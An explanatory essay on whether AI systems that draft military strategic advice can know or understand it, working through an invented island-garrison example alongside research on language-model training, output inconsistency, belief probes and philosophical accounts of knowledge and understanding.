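# Whether an AI system can know or understand the strategic advice it gives, and how its reasoning can be checked

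## What does an AI system produce when it gives strategic advice?

A strategic recommendation is advice on what to do against an opponent who will respond. Governments have long taken such advice from officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts. Military staffs now also get drafts of it from software, some of which contains a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer requests. This raises the questions of whether such a system can know or understand anything about the situation it advises on, and how the people who receive the advice could find out what it is based on. A staff can ask human advisers where they trained, cross-examine them and recall how their earlier judgements turned out. The equivalent checks for a language model are much less clear.

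### The island case

Suppose a government holds a small island with no troops on it, which a neighbour also claims. The neighbour begins a large naval exercise nearby, and the government asks an AI system whether to send troops. The system returns a short memo that recommends sending them now because the exercise is cover for a landing, a garrison would deter it, and sending troops needlessly would do less harm than losing the island.

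The memorandum mixes four judgments that need different kinds of support: a reading of the facts (the exercise is cover for an invasion force), a causal claim (troops on the island make a landing less likely), a forecast of the opponent's behaviour (the neighbour will land if the island stays empty, but back down rather than strike if troops are there) and a weighing of aims (an unnecessary deployment is less bad than losing the island). Reconnaissance could support the reading of the facts, but not the weighing of aims, which depends on what the government values.

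An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Losing the island counts as a loss of 100 units, and keeping a garrison there counts as a loss of 10. The chance of a landing is p without the garrison and half that with it. For simplicity, the example assumes that any landing takes the island. The expected loss is then 100p without the garrison and 50p + 10 with it, so the garrison is the better choice when p is greater than 0.2.

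More generally, if the island is worth L, the garrison costs C and it removes a share r of the risk, the advice is right when p is greater than C/(rL). Small changes to any part move the threshold a long way:

| Assumption | When the garrison is right |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | p above 0.2 |
| Garrison removes a quarter of the risk, not half | p above 0.4 |
| Garrison removes a tenth of the risk | Never |
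| Losing the island costs 40, not 100 | p above 0.5 |
| Garrison raises the chance of a landing | Never |

The last row matters most because if the garrison would provoke a landing, the advice is wrong at every p, however good the intelligence about the exercise. In a milder case, the garrison still halves the risk from a neighbour that was going to land anyway, but has a one-in-ten chance of provoking one that was not. The expected loss with the garrison then becomes 50p + 10(1 − p) + 10, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to one third.

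The memorandum's closing reason, that a false alarm is less harmful than a loss, is true on the original numbers (10 against 100). It is still true when p is 0.1, but the garrison then raises the government's expected loss from 10 to 15. So a recommendation can be wrong even when the reason given for it is true and sounds sensible, and a reader who checks only whether each sentence is plausible will miss the error.

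### How a language model writes the memorandum

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training begins with ordinary text, in which the model predicts each next token and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections when the prediction is off. Most developers disclose little about this process, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions for a family of models. Those models first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including a large collection of academic papers. They then trained on another 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, on up to 1,024 specialised chips.

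The result is a base model, which continues text. Further training teaches it to answer questions. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model on worked examples with long written reasoning, then on contrasting pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score strengthens the tendencies behind the good ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, identifies human preference between answers and checks against a verifiable result as two common sources of that score. Such checks suit mathematics and code.

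A program can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but no program can run the island crisis twice, once with the garrison and once without. Whatever a model has learned about giving this kind of advice therefore probably comes from text about past crises, skills that carry over from checkable tasks, and judgements about which answers look good. All three have some value, but training on those judgements rewards a persuasive memorandum whether or not p exceeds 0.2.

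Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. They produce it token by token, like all their output, and each token influences those that follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this effect with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without reasoning text answers "sugar cube" and then fits every line of the riddle to sugar cubes. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chooses the bean. Its explanation is less tidy than the one for the wrong answer, because one sentence calls the pencil and the candle good fits for reasons that count against them. In the island memorandum, the words "reinforce now" also come before the word "because". Without a chain of thought, the model wrote its reasons after its conclusion. It may have computed something like those reasons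 beforehand, but readers cannot tell from the text alone.

The final step is sampling. The software draws the next token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. Even at that setting, the same request can produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test that gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

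The outputs differed because a server processes many users' requests in groups, and the size of the group, which changes with demand, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different most likely token. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A buyer who controls the machines and accepts the delay can therefore get repeatable output. Customers of a hosted service have less control, and *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0. Reasoning models are also more prone to the problem because, according to *Understanding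 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

An AI system asked for the same strategic advice several times can give substantially different recommendations. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a fictional confrontation over the Taiwan Strait and asked for a recommendation to the president. They drew 20 answers in each simulation at temperature 1, the default, and scored every pair for difference in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a calibration test, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. All five models' answers varied far more than synonyms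 or reordering would explain, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but the mechanism is the same. The government has one sample from the range of memoranda the system could have written. If it asked 20 times and got "reinforce" 14 times, it would learn something about how likely the model is to recommend reinforcing, but it could not conclude that the neighbour has a 70% chance of landing.

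### Game engines and decision-support systems

Software that plays games of conflict chooses its moves differently. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself. To choose a move, it generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves under each arrangement, estimates the value of the resulting positions, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did best. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays a chess variant with hidden pieces. Obscuro reached superhuman strength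 by searching during play, using a function borrowed from an ordinary chess engine to score positions.

Each of the four parts of the island memorandum has a counterpart in Ataraxos. The generated arrangements correspond to the reading of the facts, the rules determine what each move causes, the simulated replies are the forecast, and winning is the only aim. An engineer can inspect each part and check what value the program gave to the move it rejected. But somebody must supply the rules and the aim, and Sokota and colleagues limit the practical promise of their method to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Nobody has such a simulator for the neighbour's cabinet. A language model will give advice without one, which is its main attraction but also makes its advice harder to check.

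The two systems' outputs also vary for different reasons. Strong Stratego play requires a good deal of randomness because an opponent can exploit a predictable player, and Ataraxos learns how often to make each move. A language model's answers to the island question vary because of sampling and server load, and nothing in that process calculates how unpredictable the government should be.

A military staff will probably encounter either kind of program as part of a decision-support system, software that assembles information or proposes actions while a person formally decides. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) relays the service's account of a 2025 experiment in which two suppliers' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, about 300 per problem, and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent.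 A person made the final decisions, but nobody reads 300 options under time pressure, so much of the selection happens in the ranking. In a system like this, the island memorandum might come from a database of ship movements, a language model that summarises it, a separate program that scores the options and an officer who rewrites the last paragraph.

### Which system, and what does it grasp?

The memorandum raises three separate questions: whether the advice is good, whether the system understands why, and whether anyone can establish either. If p is in fact 0.4 and a garrison would halve it, the advice is good even if the model merely repeated an old newspaper column. A system that correctly represented every dependence in the case could still give bad advice if its report on the exercise was a week out of date. And a government might receive good advice from a system that understood the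 reasons, but be unable to show before the deadline that the advice was good or that the system understood it.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) put the question about grasping in the form "Does S understand T?" and ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify both the system S and the target T. They distinguish a general class of technique (language models as such), a particular trained model, a trained model with resources such as databases or human instructions, and an ensemble of models, resources and people. In an ensemble, understanding need not belong to any single member.

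In the island's case, a bare model whose training ended last year has no information about this month's exercise. The same model with access to naval reports may have plenty. The model and the staff together may realise that the neighbour holds the exercise every autumn, because one officer remembers it. Evidence about one of these systems does not necessarily apply to another, so one cannot learn much about the staff by testing the bare model, or about the model from the staff's good record. Some commercial products also pass requests between several models under one name, which makes the systems harder to tell apart.

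The question should also specify what the system is supposed to understand. A system might understand amphibious landings well but not the neighbour's domestic politics at all, so "Does it understand the crisis?" is too vague to test. The right kind of question is whether this model, given these reports, grasps how the neighbour's decision to land depends on whether there is a garrison.

Chen and colleagues also explain why good results may not answer it. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance and the recorded observations do not. Someone who thinks that performance constitutes understanding, at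 least in part, may conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who treats performance only as evidence of what is inside can prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. A new input separates the programs. If the table has entries for two and three seconds but none for two and a half, LOOK-UP fails, while EQUATION returns about 31 metres. (What understanding requires is a matter of dispute in philosophy, and the dispute affects which of these verdicts is right.)

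An adviser on the island could work in either way. One version finds the stored crisis that most resembles the present one and returns what commentators recommended at the time. The other represents how the expected loss depends on p, the effect of the garrison and the two costs. Both write "reinforce now". The first might score better on a test of historical cases, since real crises include details that a four-number formula leaves out, much as LOOK-UP's entries include the effect of air resistance. But if the brief adds that the neighbour's leader has publicly promised to answer any garrison with an immediate landing, and that the government's analysts believe him, the second adviser uses this to revise its estimate of the garrison's effect, and its recommendation reverses. The first changes its answer only if its store contains a crisis with such a promise.

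## Can the system know that its recommendation is right?

An adviser that reverses its recommendation when the neighbour's leader makes a credible threat has responded sensibly to a new fact, but it may still not know that the new recommendation is right. On the traditional philosophical analysis, someone knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, they have good justification for believing it, and they are not right merely by luck. Consciousness is not one of these conditions, so *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that we must either accept that an AI system without any experience could have knowledge or adopt a different analysis.

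One claim in the island memorandum is that the exercise is cover for a landing. Whether this is true depends on the neighbour's plans, which the government may never learn. If troops arrive and no landing follows, the garrison may have deterred one, or the neighbour may never have intended one. The claim could still be true, so the system could know something that nobody can confirm.

### Right by luck

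In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man who mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. A real sheep is standing out of his sight, so his belief is true. It is also justified by what he saw, but it isn't knowledge.

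The same thing could happen with the island. Suppose the system reads a report from last year, when the neighbour loaded landing craft for an exercise, but a poor scan makes the date look like this week's. The system concludes that a landing is coming. The neighbour is planning one, but with soldiers hidden on civilian ferries, which none of the reports mention. The system has reasoned soundly from what it read, but its conclusion is right only by accident. It will withdraw its correct advice if someone supplies a cleaner scan. Even if the advice stands, the garrison may watch the beach while the ferries unload in the harbour.

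Sampling adds another kind of luck, because the system can give different recommendations from the same evidence. Many philosophers hold that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. But when the recommendation can vary in this way, a government that received the right one could easily have received the wrong one. Whether the system itself was lucky depends on whether it has a stable belief even though its text varies.

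### Does the system believe what it writes?

Sceptics such as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argue that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans form accurate beliefs in some areas, partly because accurate beliefs help them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise represent which sentences are true because that improves its predictions. This argument shows only that a model could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out not to have any.

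Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. If someone would rather receive a dollar if the neighbour lands than if it doesn't, their choice shows which outcome they think is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and there is little reason to think it would want it. They therefore look for an internal marker of truth that the model attaches to a sentence and uses to work out what to write. They propose four criteria for such a marker, all of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

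Accuracy requires the marker to be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Testers need to know the answers, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims about future world events. On the island, a test could cover the range of a landing craft but not the neighbour's intentions.

Coherence requires the marker to respect logic and probability, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. If it gives "the neighbour will land" a probability of 0.7, it should give "the neighbour will not land" about 0.3. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Some probes had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same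 as guessing. The probes had detected something that matched truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

Uniformity requires the same marker to work across subjects. This matters a great deal for strategy, because someone could then test the marker on the locations of cities and trust it on a neighbour's intentions. The evidence in 2024 was discouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which the pattern for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

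The final requirement, use, is that the marker influences the output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk. If a researcher flips its marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and it then recommends a newspaper, the model was probably using the marker. In the island case, a researcher could flip the marker for "troops deter this neighbour" and see whether the recommendation changes.

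Fierro and colleagues show that whether a model knows something can depend on how strictly its beliefs are required to cohere. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a belief to fit with everything else the believer accepts. It does know this under a looser definition, which requires mostly correct predictions on relevant matters. Most people would also know much less under the strict definition, so it seems too demanding as a general standard. But some contradictions matter more than others. Suppose a memorandum states that a garrison will deter the neighbour, and later that the neighbour's leader has too much to lose by backing down. This contradiction is serious because the case for the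 garrison depends on whether it would deter the neighbour.

### Reasons and reliability

On one view of justification, the system needs good reasons for its conclusion. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model's justification could consist of sources it cites, training data that researchers trace, or reasoning whose steps someone has checked. A language model can easily write out reasons for expecting a landing. But a reason justifies a belief only if the belief is based on it, and the model may have reached its conclusion some other way.

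Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, avoids this difficulty. It holds that a belief is justified if a dependable process produced it, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. People can recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. Reliabilism is probably the best basis for saying that a machine can know something, since it doesn't require the system to explain itself or anyone to decode its internal activity. If a program identifies loaded transport ships in satellite images and is right 98% of the time, reliabilists have little reason to treat it differently from a human analyst with the same record.

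A crisis is harder because it happens only once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system has assessed 200 naval exercises and later evidence showed whether each assessment was correct. The table shows its successes counted in four ways, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Past cases counted | Correct | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| All naval exercises | 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
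| Exercises near disputed territory | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Exercises by this neighbour near disputed territory | 2 of 3 | 21% to 94% |
| Exercises near this island under this leader | None yet | Unknown |

Each row describes the record correctly, but the rows imply very different levels of reliability in the present crisis. This is the reference-class problem. The lower rows resemble the present crisis more closely but contain too few cases to establish much, and the record doesn't determine which row to use. The choice matters a lot because the 90% in the first row comes mostly from exercises that involved no dispute.

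As with understanding, someone has to specify which system the record is about, and after the supplier updates it, the whole table may describe a version that is no longer in use. Unlike the weather, the neighbour can also partly control which past cases the present one resembles. If it wants to achieve surprise, it will try to make the exercise look like those that the system correctly judged to be harmless.

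### Tacit and instrumental knowledge

Some philosophers credit language models with kinds of knowledge that require less than the traditional analysis does. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can have tacit knowledge, a notion that Martin Davies applied to neural networks in 1990. An expert system has explicit knowledge because it consults a database of rules that programmers wrote. A network may merely behave as if it followed a rule, and many different rules may fit the same behaviour. Tacit knowledge falls between these two cases because it requires an internal structure that produces the behaviour, but nobody can simply read the rule off.

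Davies set three constraints. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, as text does. A single mechanism must handle all inputs that concern the same fact, such as questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, however they are worded. Those inputs must also share a property that directs them to the mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks would fail this last constraint because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding relaxes it, arguing that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing. She argues that language models have such representations because they place words with related meanings close together.

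Her main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early open language model. They identified layers that seemed to matter most for recalling a fact, then altered those layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had stored each sentence separately, as LOOK-UP stored its times and distances, changing one entry would not have affected the paraphrases. This is good evidence that language models do more than repeat strings of words, and it gives researchers a way to test the claim of tacit knowledge.

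Budding notes that the edits were imperfect, and that when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work, edits in other places succeeded about as often, so the method may not locate the fact it changes. She also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word, since ordinary knowledge seems to require concepts and beliefs. The word is also doubtful because, after the edit, GPT-J had much the same kind of structure for a falsehood as it previously had for a fact. None of Davies's constraints requires truth, so tacit knowledge in this sense is closer to the belief condition than to knowledge as a whole. A system could have tacit "knowledge" that garrisons deter this neighbour when in fact they provoke it.

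In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul (2023) grant that language models have instrumental knowledge, the ability to do certain linguistic and other tasks. They suggest that this may be a new kind of knowledge and contrast it with the worldly knowledge that people ordinarily have. In their view, how close instrumental knowledge comes to worldly knowledge depends on how far the language model's abilities incorporate world models, which are internal representations that preserve the structure of a situation.

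An account of knowledge based on abilities has some appeal, partly because it can include animals. A dog that always finds its way home knows the way in some sense, though it can't state or defend a route. By the same standard, a system that can summarise naval reports, notice inconsistencies and draft options knows quite a lot. But Yildirim and Paul also suggest that models may balance the resources needed to use a structured world model against the demands of common tasks. If that's right, competence at routine staff work is weak evidence of how a system would perform in an unprecedented crisis, where shortcuts that worked on common tasks are most likely to fail.

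Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 researchers for a 2024 paper and found that they disagreed about whether language models can know things. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. When asked whether the language models of the time knew anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. Few respondents in either group thought that only humans can have knowledge.

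The most popular definition, accepted by 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists, treats knowledge as belief that comes from intellectual virtue, which roughly means that the believer aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. Language models may have trouble meeting this definition, since developers train them partly on which answers people prefer. The survey was small, it recorded opinions about the models of its time, and some of its definitions are loose. For example, 84% of the philosophers rejected a version of Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts. But Fierro and colleagues interpret that view, for a language model, as having a claim in a "knowledge bank", so the rejection is only weak evidence against Williamson's own position.

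### Keeping beliefs and facts apart

A strategic adviser also has to keep track of what other people believe. The neighbour may wrongly believe that the government would never fight for the island, and an adviser that confuses this belief with the facts will misjudge what the neighbour does next. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 language models on such distinctions in a November 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an earlier version, describes 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from true and false statements in ten subject areas. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

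Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. They tended to correct the user instead. The newer models judged plain statements of fact correctly about 91% of the time. They also did much better with other people's beliefs ("Mary believes that..."), where accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. This result is the most relevant to reasoning about an opponent, and it is fairly reassuring. *Belief in the Machine* found that models had more difficulty with layered questions, such as whether James knows that Mary knows something. Deterrence often has this form, because the neighbour must know that the government knows about the landing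 plan.

The study included GPT-4o and DeepSeek models but was too early to include models from 2026. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) followed it up with ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The accuracy gap between true and false claims was 28 percentage points for "I believe" and 50 points for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points in the opposite direction. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims also dropped sharply when the user claimed to be 100% confident. If an officer wrote "I am 100% confident that the exercise is routine" and asked the system only to record her view, it might therefore dispute whether the exercise was routine.

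Nguyen and Salim attribute most of this to the models misunderstanding the task and checking whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. A single instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four common expressions of belief. So these models could often distinguish belief from truth but didn't by default. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models. Neither study shows whether a model has knowledge of its own. Still, staff who use a model to record competing assessments should tell it explicitly whether to check them.

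### Can anyone know that the government should reinforce?

The claim "You should reinforce" is in one way easier to know than the claim that a landing is coming. Suppose the evidence supports a p of 0.3, and the other numbers are as before. The expected loss is 30 without the garrison and 25 with it, so reinforcing is the right choice given the evidence, even if it later emerges that the neighbour never planned a landing. The system doesn't need to know whether the neighbour will land, or even have a precise p, since any value above 0.2 leads to the same advice. It does need good grounds for thinking that the garrison would halve the risk.

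Whether the recommendation is right also depends on what the government values, which makes it harder to know. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgments can be true in the way that claims about ships can. Someone who thinks value judgments express attitudes rather than state facts will deny that anyone, human or machine, knows that losing the island is ten times as bad as keeping a garrison there.

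The government can avoid this dispute by supplying the values itself. "If losing the island counts as a loss of 100 and the garrison as a loss of 10, reinforcing has the lower expected loss" is true or false like any factual claim, and a system could know it. If the request omits those figures, the system has to assume them. A system that assumes a loss of 40 for the island will advise against a garrison at p = 0.3, although it agrees with the government about every fact. If ministers disagree about what the island is worth, the government has no settled aim for the system to know. The system would then answer honestly by stating which valuations favour a garrison.

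### Testimony or instrument?

The government might learn something from the system even if the system knows nothing. A thermometer has no knowledge, but people can know the temperature by reading one, because they have checked that its reading depends on the temperature. Testimony works differently, because the listener relies on the speaker's competence and honesty. A colonel who gives a minister an assessment vouches for it, can answer questions about it, and may lose her post if she was careless.

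The island memorandum reads like testimony, but the system has no post or reputation to lose if it writes "I am highly confident" and is wrong. Its assurance is therefore no substitute for someone vouching for the memorandum, such as an officer who checks it or a supplier who accepts liability for it.

It seems better to treat the system as an instrument, though an unusual one. A good thermometer gives nearly the same reading twice, whereas the models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested gave widely differing recommendations in the same crisis. Models, unlike thermometers, are also adjusted according to which answers people like. Checking an instrument requires past cases with known answers, so the reference-class problem applies here too. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can sometimes trust a system without examining its internal activity, for instance if its estimates of its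 own uncertainty are dependable. But showing that they are dependable also requires a record of relevant cases.

The answer may therefore differ between parts of the memorandum. A count of ships from satellite images can be treated as an instrument reading, because analysts can compare many such counts with what was in port. Analysts have no comparable way to check the forecast of how the neighbour's cabinet will respond, and no witness vouches for it. An officer who works through that forecast and signs it gives the government her own testimony. If she signs only because the system has usually been right, the government still has only the system's record to rely on.

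## What would it take to understand the situation?

An officer who works through the forecast before signing it has to connect the facts as well as check them. Suppose the staff's file contains three true statements: the neighbour's landing craft can't operate in waves above two metres, the autumn storms usually arrive in three weeks, and the exercise will last five weeks. The officer could know all three and still miss that a landing, if one is coming, will probably come before the storms. By connecting them, the officer will also notice the option of keeping the neighbour talking until the weather turns.

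Philosophers usually describe understanding as a grasp of such connections. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects several versions of this idea. Stephen Grimm writes of seeing how parts hang together, and Jonathan Kvanvig of grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Alison Hills emphasises what this grasp lets people do, such as cope with new circumstances and work out what would follow if the facts were different. James Woodward's version is the easiest to turn into a test because, as Chen and colleagues explain, he thinks the metaphor of "seeing" connections means being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?"

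An adviser who understands the situation can tell which changes to it matter. If the garrison in the island example cost 30 units instead of 10, and the other original numbers stayed the same, the threshold for sending it would rise from a p of 0.2 to 0.6. If the exercise had twice as many frigates but all the landing craft were in dry dock, p should fall, because the extra frigates can't put an army ashore.

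The four-number formula simplifies the situation by assuming that any landing takes the island. Philosophers disagree about whether an inaccurate picture can provide understanding. Some point to the frictionless planes of physics, which help people understand real slopes although no such plane exists. Others reply that only the accurate parts of such a picture help. Either way, an adviser who uses the formula should know when its assumption could mislead, for instance if the island's police could hold the harbour until help arrived.

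Chen and colleagues sort accounts of machine understanding into two main kinds, those that define understanding by what a system can do and those that define it by what is inside the system. Either kind can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience.

### Abilities

On an ability-based account, a system understands something if it performs well across the right range of tasks, and nothing more is required for it to "really" understand. Ludwig Wittgenstein's followers hold a similar view of language, that a person understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts. On this account, the island system understands how a landing depends on the garrison if its answers stay correct when someone changes the facts, including to combinations that are new to it.

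It is hard to tell which ability a set of correct answers demonstrates. If a supplier tunes a system on 50 published variations of the island case, the government learns very little from a perfect score on those 50. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat a test score as evidence of a more general ability, rather than as understanding itself. That evidence gets weaker when developers optimise for the test.

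The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related view, that a system has beliefs and aims if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it does, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. For example, someone could predict a chess program's next move by tracing its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

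The staff could apply this to the island system by assuming that it wants to keep the island and believes that a garrison deters the neighbour. They would then predict that it will withdraw its recommendation if it learns that a garrison would provoke a landing. If such predictions keep succeeding, Dennett would say that the system has the belief. If the staff can predict its advice better from the order in which the request lists the options, attributing the belief to the system does not help them predict what it will advise.

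A common objection to this stance is that it attributes beliefs and desires too easily, since even a thermostat would "want" the room to be warm. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case, where talk of wanting adds almost nothing to a description of the mechanism. For a government, the greater limitation is that the stance justifies predictions about the adviser but not trust in its advice. The staff could perfectly predict a system's recommendations even if its beliefs about the neighbour were false.

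In 1981, Ned Block described a look-up machine as an argument against defining intelligence by performance, and the argument applies equally to understanding. The machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but the people who compiled the conversations did all the thinking. If the machine understands nothing, understanding requires more than performance.

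Critics reply that nobody could build Block's table. If each of 100 successive words allowed only ten sensible choices, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block's objection to the definition still stands, because it requires only a conceivable machine. But the reply does help anyone who uses performance as evidence of understanding, because a real system that gives good advice on a great many new briefs can't have stored an answer to each. It must use something more compact, which could be a grasp of what depends on what or a cruder shortcut that happens to work on those briefs.

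Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models memorise some fragments of text word for word and rely on shallow correlations for some tasks, but also form more general mechanisms. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task, since a model might work out the garrison's cost properly and still take its view of the neighbour's resolve from a cliché.

### Internal models

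People who hold a model-based account would look inside the system for this mechanism. They think the system must internally represent how the neighbour's decision depends on the garrison, and must use that representation when it writes its advice. Chen and colleagues compare a system that doesn't use its representation to a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it.

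Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels at which a model might grasp connections. In the island case, conceptual understanding would mean recognising that "drills", "manoeuvres" and "the autumn exercise" refer to the same thing. Understanding the state of the world would mean tracking particular facts, such as which ships have loaded troops. Principled understanding would mean having a general rule that unites many cases, such as that a threat's effect depends on whether the other side believes it. The advice needs all three, but only a general rule would help much in a crisis unlike any in the training text.

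In 1980 John Searle argued that no program could be enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes back answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker, but understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running the same program does nothing that the person doesn't do, so Searle concluded that running the program can't give the computer understanding either.

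The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and any notes the person makes. The whole system might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although none of her brain cells does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The person would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply think this assumes what Searle needs to prove, because the memorised program might support an understanding that the person can't access or report.

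The systems reply seems right that a part's ignorance doesn't prove the whole is ignorant, but it doesn't show that the whole understands anything. Whether it does depends largely on what the book contains. If the book only stored answers, the room would be another version of Block's machine. But a book with rules for tracking who has threatened whom, and for revising a forecast when a threat is withdrawn, would at least have the structure that a model-based account requires.

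In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that a system could have a world model that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and still fall short of human understanding. One of their cases is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which pop back up after they fall so that signals can travel repeatedly through the network. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that check for possible divisors. A signal runs down the "divisor stretch" if a loop finds a divisor, and down the "prime stretch" if none does.

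Suppose an observer asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A system that tracks every domino can answer that no domino next to it fell. Asked why those didn't fall, the system can go back another step, and eventually it will report that no pattern of motion from the first domino reaches this one. These answers are true, but they leave out the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. Primality also explains what would happen in other cases. If the row had 642 dominoes, the divisor stretch would fall because 642 is even, and the same explanation would hold for a silicon computer.

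Deterrence is similar. Suppose the government sends the garrison and the rival's landing craft stay in port. A complete log of ships and signals would show that the crews got no order to sail because the rival cabinet gave none to its admiral. "The garrison deterred the cabinet" explains the same events at a different level, and suggests what would have happened without the garrison. A system could track every ship perfectly and still lack this explanation.

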